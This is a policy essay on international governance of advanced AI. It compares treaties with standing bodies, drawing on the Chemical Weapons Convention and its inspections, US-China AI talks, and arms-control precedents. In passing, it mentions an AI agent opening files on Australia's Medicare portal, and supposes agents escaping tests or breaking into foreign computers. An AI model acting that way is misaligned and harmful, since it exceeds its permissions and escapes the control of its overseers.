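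The mandate of an international AI body would be under unusual pressure to expand because so many activities use AI. At the Security Council debate on 23 September, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called on technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Much of the speech he probably had in mind is lawful in the United States. An American senator could reasonably fear that an agency created to test whether models can help with biological weapons would also receive requests to test them for political opinions.

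Careful drafting can reduce this danger, for instance by requiring every member's consent to any new power. But that rule also makes it hard to add a power that every government but one considers urgent. The danger hardly exists where a treaty sets up no organisation, because there is no governing body to vote for new powers.

### One regulator, one mistake

One argument for letting each country regulate AI for itself is that others can see which rules work and copy them, while a country's mistakes harm only itself. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this idea in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition holds for the licensing of ice companies, which was the issue in that case, but not for an AI model that anyone can download or that can attack computers abroad.

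A simple example shows where the argument works. Imagine ten national regulators that judge independently, each with a 10% chance of getting a given model wrong. If the model is dangerous and one release is enough to harm everybody, the chance that at least one regulator lets it through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single global regulator with the same error rate. But if the model is safe and useful, a single regulator would wrongly deny it to the whole world 10% of the time, while ten independent regulators would almost never all make that mistake.

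These numbers are only illustrative. Real regulators copy one another and often rely on the same developer's tests, so their errors are not independent. Most frontier developers are in just two countries, the United States and China, and with two regulators the chance of a dangerous release is 19% instead of 65%. Even with these corrections, a single regulator is still better at stopping dangers that spread but worse at avoiding needless bans.

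Kratsios worries about needless bans. He told the New Delhi summit that AI must not go the way of nuclear power, which he described as abandoned for decades. But individual countries made those decisions, not a global regulator. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France went on getting most of its electricity from nuclear plants. The example shows that national regulators can be too cautious, and also that France could keep its plants because nobody had the authority to stop it. An international minimum for AI testing would let countries be stricter but not more permissive, so they could not correct an excessively strict minimum at home.

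With the June directive, one national government made two models unavailable worldwide for eighteen days. Customers could still use other companies' models during that time, but if a global regulator suspended a whole class of models, they would have no alternative.

Kratsios also worries that central control in the name of safety would make tyranny easier. Immanuel Kant had a similar fear in 1795, when he preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to end in despotism. The strength of this objection depends on what powers the body has. Inspectors who can only read records and publish findings have little means of oppressing anyone. The fear would be reasonable if a body owned the most capable models or could decide who may have computing power, but it would be equally reasonable about a single government or company in that position. Anews reported that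 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September that no single actor should dominate AI.

### Rules written by strong states

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America also raise a sovereignty objection, but they want a share in writing international rules on AI, whereas American officials want fewer of them. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or receive standards that they had little part in writing. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize similarly warned about depending on other people's technologies and rules. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's General Assembly debate,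 compared with five delegations four years before.

China has presented itself as their ally. In December 2024 Fu told the Security Council that China opposed imposing "the rules formulated by a small number of countries" on others, China Daily reported. In September 2026 he asked for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" and attacked "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, which The Irish Times took as criticism of Pax Silica. On 24 November he called the UN the main channel for governing technology and said states should oppose using a technological lead to violate other countries' sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also warned against stretching the idea of national security to justify technological barriers.

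All this suits China's interests, since the barriers include American limits on selling it advanced chips. This kind of international governance is also less demanding than it may seem. If a framework needs consensus, China can block whatever it dislikes, and a government could cite the principle of non-interference in internal affairs to keep inspectors out. It is unclear from Fu's published remarks whether China would admit them. Beijing and Washington are therefore closer on Westphalian sovereignty than they sound in their speeches. Their open disagreement is about the UN's role and about who may sell technology to whom.

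Weaker states have good historical reason to be suspicious. The judges in the *Wimbledon* case treated the Treaty of Versailles as an ordinary exercise of German sovereignty. Krasner more carefully distinguishes contracts, which leave both sides better off, from coercion, in which a stronger state threatens a weaker one until it gives way. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes a subtler pressure. A few powerful states can go ahead with an arrangement that suits them, which removes the status quo as an option. Others then join voluntarily because staying out has become worse, even though they would have preferred that the arrangement had never been made. The United States and China could do this with AI by agreeing on a testing standard and refusing chips or models to countries that did not adopt it.

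But without a treaty, weak states still have to live with rules made by strong ones. Under President Biden, the United States wrote an export rule that placed countries such as India in what Kratsios called "a supposed second tier". President Trump repealed it, and India had no vote on either decision. Voters outside the EU have no say over its AI Act either. A multilateral negotiation at least gives small states a seat and the chance to refuse as a group. In June 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a meeting on security standards where 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update. Those delegations may still have little influence, particularly if the engineers who draft the text work for American and Chinese companies.

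### How much of the objection reaches a treaty

Unequal bargaining is an objection to any treaty, whether or not it creates an organisation. It may be a stronger objection to a private deal between the United States and China than to a body in which a small country like Belize has a vote. It is a reason to care about who takes part in the negotiations and what they get for signing, but it doesn't support leaving every country to manage alone.

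A mistaken rule can also do harm in any treaty that covers most of the world. For example, a threshold set too low would block useful models wherever the treaty applied. An agency can correct a threshold faster than governments can amend a treaty, so someone who fears a single global error might prefer a treaty that delegates some decisions to an agency.

A plain treaty reduces accountability only slightly. Voters in the next election inherit a promise they didn't make, but they can read it and elect a government that will withdraw. Accountability suffers most when officials abroad decide what risks are acceptable and send orders directly to companies. The worries that mandates will grow and power will become concentrated apply almost entirely to standing bodies, and the second is serious only when a body itself controls models or computing capacity. Kratsios therefore has good reason to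 reject a "global regulator".

His arguments are much weaker against a treaty whose inspectors establish facts and leave the consequences to governments. The United States accepted foreign inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Soviet and then Russian inspectors kept a permanent post outside a missile plant in Magna, Utah, until 2001, and Congress continued to legislate as usual. An American official who wanted to keep inspectors out of data centres would need a different argument, perhaps about trade secrets or about whether the other side would allow equally thorough inspections of its own sites.

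## How do states keep control when they join an international body?

States that join an international body usually write limits into its treaty, and often add more in their own law when they ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides examples of almost every kind of limit they use. It bans chemical weapons and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Each limit reassures governments but also makes the inspectors' job harder.

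### Joining, leaving and reservations

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Egypt and North Korea never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW has no right to inspect them. This rule protects sovereignty, but it lets the states with the most to hide stay outside. Syria stayed out until 2013, when it joined after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes.

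Members of the OPCW can also leave. Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" because of "extraordinary events", the same grounds as in most arms control treaties. The state must give 90 days' notice and explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. The notice period gives other governments some time to react, but a state that fears exposure can also withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

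A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself when it joins. For example, the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 on condition that no state could take it to the International Court of Justice under that treaty without its specific consent. When Yugoslavia tried to sue it there in 1999 over NATO's bombing, the court dismissed the case. Reservations make it easier for states to join, but if many states exempt themselves from the clause that sends disputes to the court, it can hear few cases under the treaty.

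The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its main articles. In its resolution of April 1997, the U.S. Senate (1997) claimed a constitutional right to attach reservations anyway, and it attached 28 conditions that bind the President. Most of these are instructions to the American government, so they did not formally break the ban, but some limit inspections much as a reservation would.

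### Votes and changes to the rules

Each OPCW member has one vote at the annual conference. Members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, the chair waits 24 hours before a two-thirds majority decides. Between conferences, an Executive Council of 41 states supervises the inspectors. By my reading of the quotas, its seats are divided by region alone, except that 16 go, as a rule, to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions.

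An international body can reserve seats for the states with the most at stake, which gives them more say in its decisions. An AI body could reserve seats for the countries where frontier developers are based.

Other organisations give some members more votes than others. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. A strict consensus rule lets any member block a decision. Either arrangement would reassure the United States and China about an AI body, but each country could then stop the body from acting on a danger from its own companies.

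Governments worry most about rules that change after they have joined. A single member can block an amendment to the main articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention by voting against it, and every state that voted in favour has to ratify it before it takes effect. Technical changes to the annexes, including the lists of chemicals, follow a faster route:

1. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
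2. If it recommends the change, members have 90 days to object, and silence counts as approval.
3. If anyone objects, the next conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.
4. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it, and it binds those that voted against it.

Members used this route after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. They added Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Even without an objection, the procedure can take about a year, and better algorithms could make an AI threshold considerably weaker in that time.

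The drafters kept the rules on the most intrusive inspections out of the faster route for making changes, so any member can block a change to them. The Senate also protected its own role by requiring the President to tell senators within ten days when another state proposes adding a chemical, and to consult them on whether to object.

Some treaties let a state opt out of a change instead. An amendment to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, citing its sovereignty. An opt-out stops one country from holding up the others, but it leaves members with different rules.

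### Inspection on demand

Before a routine OPCW inspection of an ordinary chemical plant, the host government gets five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A challenge inspection is much more intrusive. Any member that suspects another of a breach can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on the other's territory, whether or not the government has declared it.

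When one state requests an inspection of another under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41), and the Council may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors reach its border. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but must let inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They have up to 84 hours to inspect, and their report goes to every state in the treaty.

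The host protects its secrets through managed access, negotiating what inspectors see once they are inside. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in another way, so it cannot simply refuse.

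The delay still gives a guilty state four and a half days to clean up inside, although inspectors can record vehicles leaving and take soil or air samples at the site's edge while they wait.

### The American conditions

A treaty can also leave enforcement to national governments. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must ban chemical weapons in their own criminal law and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, no inspection can take place in the United States unless the national authority authorises it.

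National courts decide how far a law implementing a treaty reaches. After Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread chemicals on the car and mailbox of her husband's lover, federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a local crime. This control is valuable to a country with its own legal traditions, but it means the same treaty can be enforced more strictly in one country than another.

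The Senate also required a warrant for any inspection that a site's owner refuses. For a challenge inspection, that means a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Convention accommodates this by letting a host state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access.

Another condition bars sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The OPCW can still analyse samples with portable equipment or in an approved American laboratory, but other governments might doubt a clean result from a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

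Congress went furthest in 1998, with a provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* that allows the President to "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect security through managed access, but not refuse a challenge inspection altogether. A president who used this power would therefore act lawfully under U.S. law but probably breach the treaty. Any other member could pass the same law, and American inspectors would have no good answer if that government cited it.

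The Senate was much tougher on other countries. It required the President to urgently seek a challenge inspection of any country if he found persuasive evidence that it had committed a violation that threatened American security.

The United States wrote a similar security exclusion into its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009. An additional protocol gives inspectors access to more places and information than the agency's basic safeguards do. The American protocol excludes "activities with direct national security significance", along with the places and information associated with them. This hinders the IAEA relatively little, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already accepts that the United States has nuclear weapons. Inspectors could not accept the same exclusion when looking for a secret weapons programme in a country without nuclear weapons. The exclusion would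 matter more in an AI agreement, because the United States is one of the countries whose training runs others would most want to check.

Congress also kept control of the money. The Senate capped the annual American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, and exceeding the cap usually requires congressional approval. In November 2026 the United States had still not paid most of its contribution of about €17 million for the year, according to *طهران تتهم واشنطن بعرقلة عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية*, a report in the Egyptian daily Shorouk News. The OPCW's director-general had warned that she might have to suspend some monitoring in 2027. A large contributor can therefore weaken a body by not paying, without leaving it or voting against anything.

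### A power that nobody has used

No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have taken place since. The staff cannot start one themselves, because the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the director-general told the Executive Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

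Governments have preferred milder steps. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request for clarification made in March 2026. A state that receives such a request has ten days to answer. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

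A government may have good reasons not to request an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspected state had time to remove the evidence, that state can claim they cleared it. It may also request an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection could still deter some violations, but no one can tell how many from a record with no inspections.

Some members have not made the practical arrangements either. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies.

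Syria shows what can happen when inspectors depend on the host. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons that the Assad government declared, but the declaration was incomplete. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Syria had declared 26 sites, and information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others may have been involved. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, only after a new government began cooperating. No member requested a challenge inspection of a suspected site while Assad was in power, although any member could have.

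### What the American Constitution allows

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*), so a change of eight votes would have defeated it. An AI treaty would need support from both parties unless one held an unusually large majority.

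The United States can instead join through an executive agreement, which is still binding under international law. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. A president can also conclude some agreements alone, but they cannot give him powers over companies that no statute provides. Such agreements are also easier to reverse politically. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote, President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

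In 1997 the Senate declared that it would consider agreements to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. That declaration would probably not cover a rule on commercial training runs, but it might cover one that also applied to the Pentagon's models.

A country can ratify a treaty without giving decisions made under it force in its own courts. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican on death row whom the police had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review his conviction and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President Bush had instructed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the ruling nor the President's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not made such rulings enforceable in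 American courts. The United States still had a duty under international law to comply, but Texas executed Medellín that August.

*NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2006, is closer to the problem of changing an AI threshold. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had decided to allow limited exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had let American companies produce more than those decisions allowed. The court held that it could not enforce the decisions as American law. It reasoned that enforcing them might let an international meeting make law without Congress or amend a treaty without the Senate. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

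Suppose an AI body lowered its threshold for outside testing from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Congress did nothing. A company in California could train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, skip the outside test, and still comply with American law, though the United States might be in breach of the treaty. This should reassure Americans who fear orders from a foreign regulator, but it gives other governments less reason to trust that American commitments will keep up with the technology.

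Congress could reduce the delay by authorising a cabinet secretary in advance to adopt new thresholds within a fixed range, say between 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The secretary would issue each change as an American regulation, which companies could challenge in American courts. Voters could still hold a domestic official responsible, but that official could also delay a change or refuse to make it.

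### Three devices applied to a training run

Suppose the rule on outside tests for training runs came with inspectors and let members opt out of changes. If the body lowered the threshold from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the United States opted out, American companies could train models at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP without the test that their Chinese competitors needed. China would then have a strong reason to opt out as well. If it did, the new threshold would have little effect, because almost all frontier training takes place in those two countries. One compromise would let a state delay a change for six months but not reject it.

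Managed access would let a developer hide its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its code and its customers' data. Inspectors could still count chips and check electricity records. For instance, 200,000 chips that each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days. The count would show that a site could have broken the rule, but inspectors would need reliable records of the computing jobs to tell whether its chips had trained one large model or served millions of customers.

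A 108-hour delay would also do more damage at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. In that time, the developer could delete records or send a copy of the model abroad over a cable, and inspectors watching vehicles at the gate would not detect it. The treaty would have to require developers to keep secure logs from the start of each run, so that inspectors did not have to rely on what remained when they arrived.

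A national-security exclusion could exempt the most important sites from inspection. Armed forces use commercial models, and a government might classify an entire data centre because part of it does military work. If the government alone decided what to exclude, inspectors could not tell a real secret from an illegal training run. A narrower clause could protect the content of military work while still requiring the government to report the site's total computation and to show by some other means that no untested run had crossed the threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention already takes this approach to covered equipment and closed rooms. The military would still lose some secrecy, because a rival could use the total to estimate how large a model it could have trained.

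## What can a treaty without a standing body achieve?

A treaty alone can achieve quite a lot if it has few parties and limits something each side can count. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped their long-range nuclear missiles with such treaties. The same approach failed with biological weapons, which a country can make in a building that looks like a vaccine factory. On AI, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents, but by early December 2026 they had not concluded a treaty.

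### The case for agreements alone

The United States and China could sign a treaty without waiting for the other 191 members of the UN, and it would cover most of the training runs that worry people.

A narrow treaty also lets governments cooperate on one danger while they disagree about other issues. In September 1971, while American troops were still fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other "immediately" of any accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. That agreement did not require them to settle their dispute over Vietnam, and an agreement on AI incidents could likewise leave out Taiwan, censorship and chip exports.

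A treaty without a standing body avoids most of the sovereignty objection because its duties cannot grow without each side's consent. It also has no headquarters for states to compete for and no annual contribution for them to withhold. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios warned against drifting towards global governance in a September post, but also wrote there that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence".

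The price of this simplicity is that only the two governments can judge a breach or update the text.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

President Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, after which each government published its own list of results. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording but keeps the term "AI", although the White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence". The AI dialogue is seventh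 on the Chinese list, followed by the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo, which suggests that the list has little legal weight.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what notice each side would have to give the other. Stan reported that, before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security. That test might exclude incidents like the one in which an OpenAI agent opened files on Australia's Medicare portal.

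*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis written for the Institute for Security and Technology on 25 September, said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet late that night, but the description is still accurate because neither list was signed by both governments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations for the channel, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, since China was not a founding member of the network of safety institutes, but Bessent was describing only what the American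 side hoped for.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A single drone strike would fall under the first wording but might not fall under the second.

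The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, and asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, software could choose hundreds of targets the same day and the operation would still count as having human involvement.

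VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how it would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

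Nothing in this record appears to bind either country. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers only written agreements, though a spoken promise can sometimes bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that his statement bound Norway. But Ihlen was giving a definite answer to a definite request, whereas Bessent was describing an understanding to a television interviewer and stated its terms inconsistently.

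The two armed forces also promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They had not finished it by early December, and differences within the American administration had slowed the work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, but relations have become more difficult. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report, describes a new American warning to companies about doing business in China and tighter limits on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips abroad.

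### What a hotline can do

The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 is the obvious precedent for the incident channel. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both governments resorted to radio broadcasts. They signed a short memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. The line used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think.

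In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt. President Johnson sent aircraft from a nearby carrier and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders watching the planes on radar might otherwise have thought they had another purpose. The two governments avoided a possible misunderstanding with little effort and without involving any international official.

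A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents went further than the hotline by requiring notification. The published American and Chinese lists require no such notification for AI and include only a channel that either side may use.

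A short treaty between two countries could require each government to notify the other within 24 hours whenever an AI system being tested on its territory breaks into computers in the other country. The notice would identify the system and say whether the developer has stopped it. Such a treaty would work partly without inspectors, because the victim would often discover the intrusion and could then ask why it had not been warned. It would work less well for a dangerous result inside a laboratory, which outsiders might never hear about.

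*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, calls the incident channel "the minimum foundation" and argues that it must eventually include other countries. That seems right, at least for incidents, since an agent that escapes from a test in California could reach a hospital network in Mumbai as easily as one in Shanghai.

### Counting missiles

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor. Complaints went to a Standing Consultative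 Commission which, despite its name, was a regular meeting between officials from the two countries, with no authority over either government.

SALT limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union both largely obeyed the treaty, but their arsenals grew because they kept fitting several warheads to each missile. An AI treaty that limited only training compute could fail in a similar way if developers gained dangerous capabilities by running finished models for longer on each problem.

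Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers and no more than 1,550 warheads on them. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. The two countries exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year.

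At a missile base, inspection worked roughly as follows:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming to a point of entry, without naming the base.
2. After landing, the inspectors named the base, and the host had to stop moving weapons in and out of it.
3. The base commander told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried.
4. The inspectors picked one missile and counted the objects on its front end. The host could put covers over them to protect the design but could not disguise how many there were.

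Under New START, Americans inspected Russian weapons and Russians inspected American ones. The base commander did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration about any of them was risky. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline, and by February 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Disputes went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had no independent staff and took no votes.

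The arrangement then broke down. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, with the war in Ukraine under way, Russia refused to resume them. It also called off a commission meeting planned for Cairo that November. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data in response. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

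Governments have not replaced it. In September 2026 Trump was still calling for arms control negotiations with Russia and China, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times reported that the leaders of the three countries have since issued a joint statement on subjects ranging from nuclear risk reduction to UN reform and energy supplies.

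An international inspectorate probably would not have saved New START. Russia could have turned away an agency's inspectors as easily as it turned away Americans. But an agency could have told other countries what it had found. Germany and Japan had a strong interest in the size of Russia's arsenal but no right to inspect it, so they depended on what Washington told them. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres under a similar treaty, every other country would have to trust two governments that both had reasons to keep developing AI.

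### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 without inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government had helped to write the convention and was one of its three depositary governments. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, an agency that secretly worked on weapons while openly making vaccines and other medical products. The programme, which also included military laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living or working downwind. When the United States asked about it, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.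 Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a ban without inspection can fail completely, but it does not prove that inspectors would have succeeded. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss real cheats while exposing trade secrets and American biodefence work. Iraq offers some evidence on both sides. UN inspectors went there in 1991 with much wider powers than the protocol would have given, yet Iraq did not admit to making biological agents until July 1995, after the inspectors had shown that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

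The convention still achieved something. No government today openly claims the right to own biological weapons, and a state that wants them has to hide the work from most of its own scientists.

A data centre, like a vaccine factory and unlike a missile silo, can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Whether outsiders could tell the difference depends on methods of checking AI commitments that are still at an early stage. If those methods proved poor, a treaty banning certain training runs would depend mostly on trust, and the more cautious country would put itself at a disadvantage by complying.

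### General duties first, numbers later

Governments that cannot agree on exact limits can start with a framework convention and add protocols as they learn more. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested this for AI at the UN on 26 September 2026. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him asking states to explore "all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. His proposal could extend beyond a treaty, because he also raised the possibility of an institution to set common technical standards.

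Singapore has not published a draft treaty. A first version would probably require countries to cooperate on research, report serious incidents and meet every year. The Council of Europe's convention on AI already has much of this structure, but its exemptions for defence and research exclude most of what worried Balakrishnan.

The ozone treaty is the best example of this method working. Two years after the vague Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. By 1992 they had moved up the deadline for ending production in rich countries to the start of 1996.

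They could move that quickly because the protocol has a special procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already controls. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. In practice the parties have agreed by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

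In 1990 the US Congress instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs. In the methyl bromide case, a court refused to enforce decisions made under the protocol, but those decisions concerned exemptions rather than tighter timetables.

An AI protocol could copy the voting rule so that its parties could lower a compute threshold from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a new round of ratifications. Its drafters might replace the rule's two groups of countries with states that host frontier developers and states that do not. At present, though, a majority of the host states would in effect require both the United States and China, so each would keep a veto.

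The Montreal Protocol also made it expensive for countries to stay outside. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 exports to them. They later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the protocol could avoid these bans by proving that it followed the rules. South Korea, which had a growing electronics and appliance industry, joined in 1992, and accounts of the protocol usually credit the trade restrictions. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply and a fund to help pay for new equipment, which mattered a great deal to China and India. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

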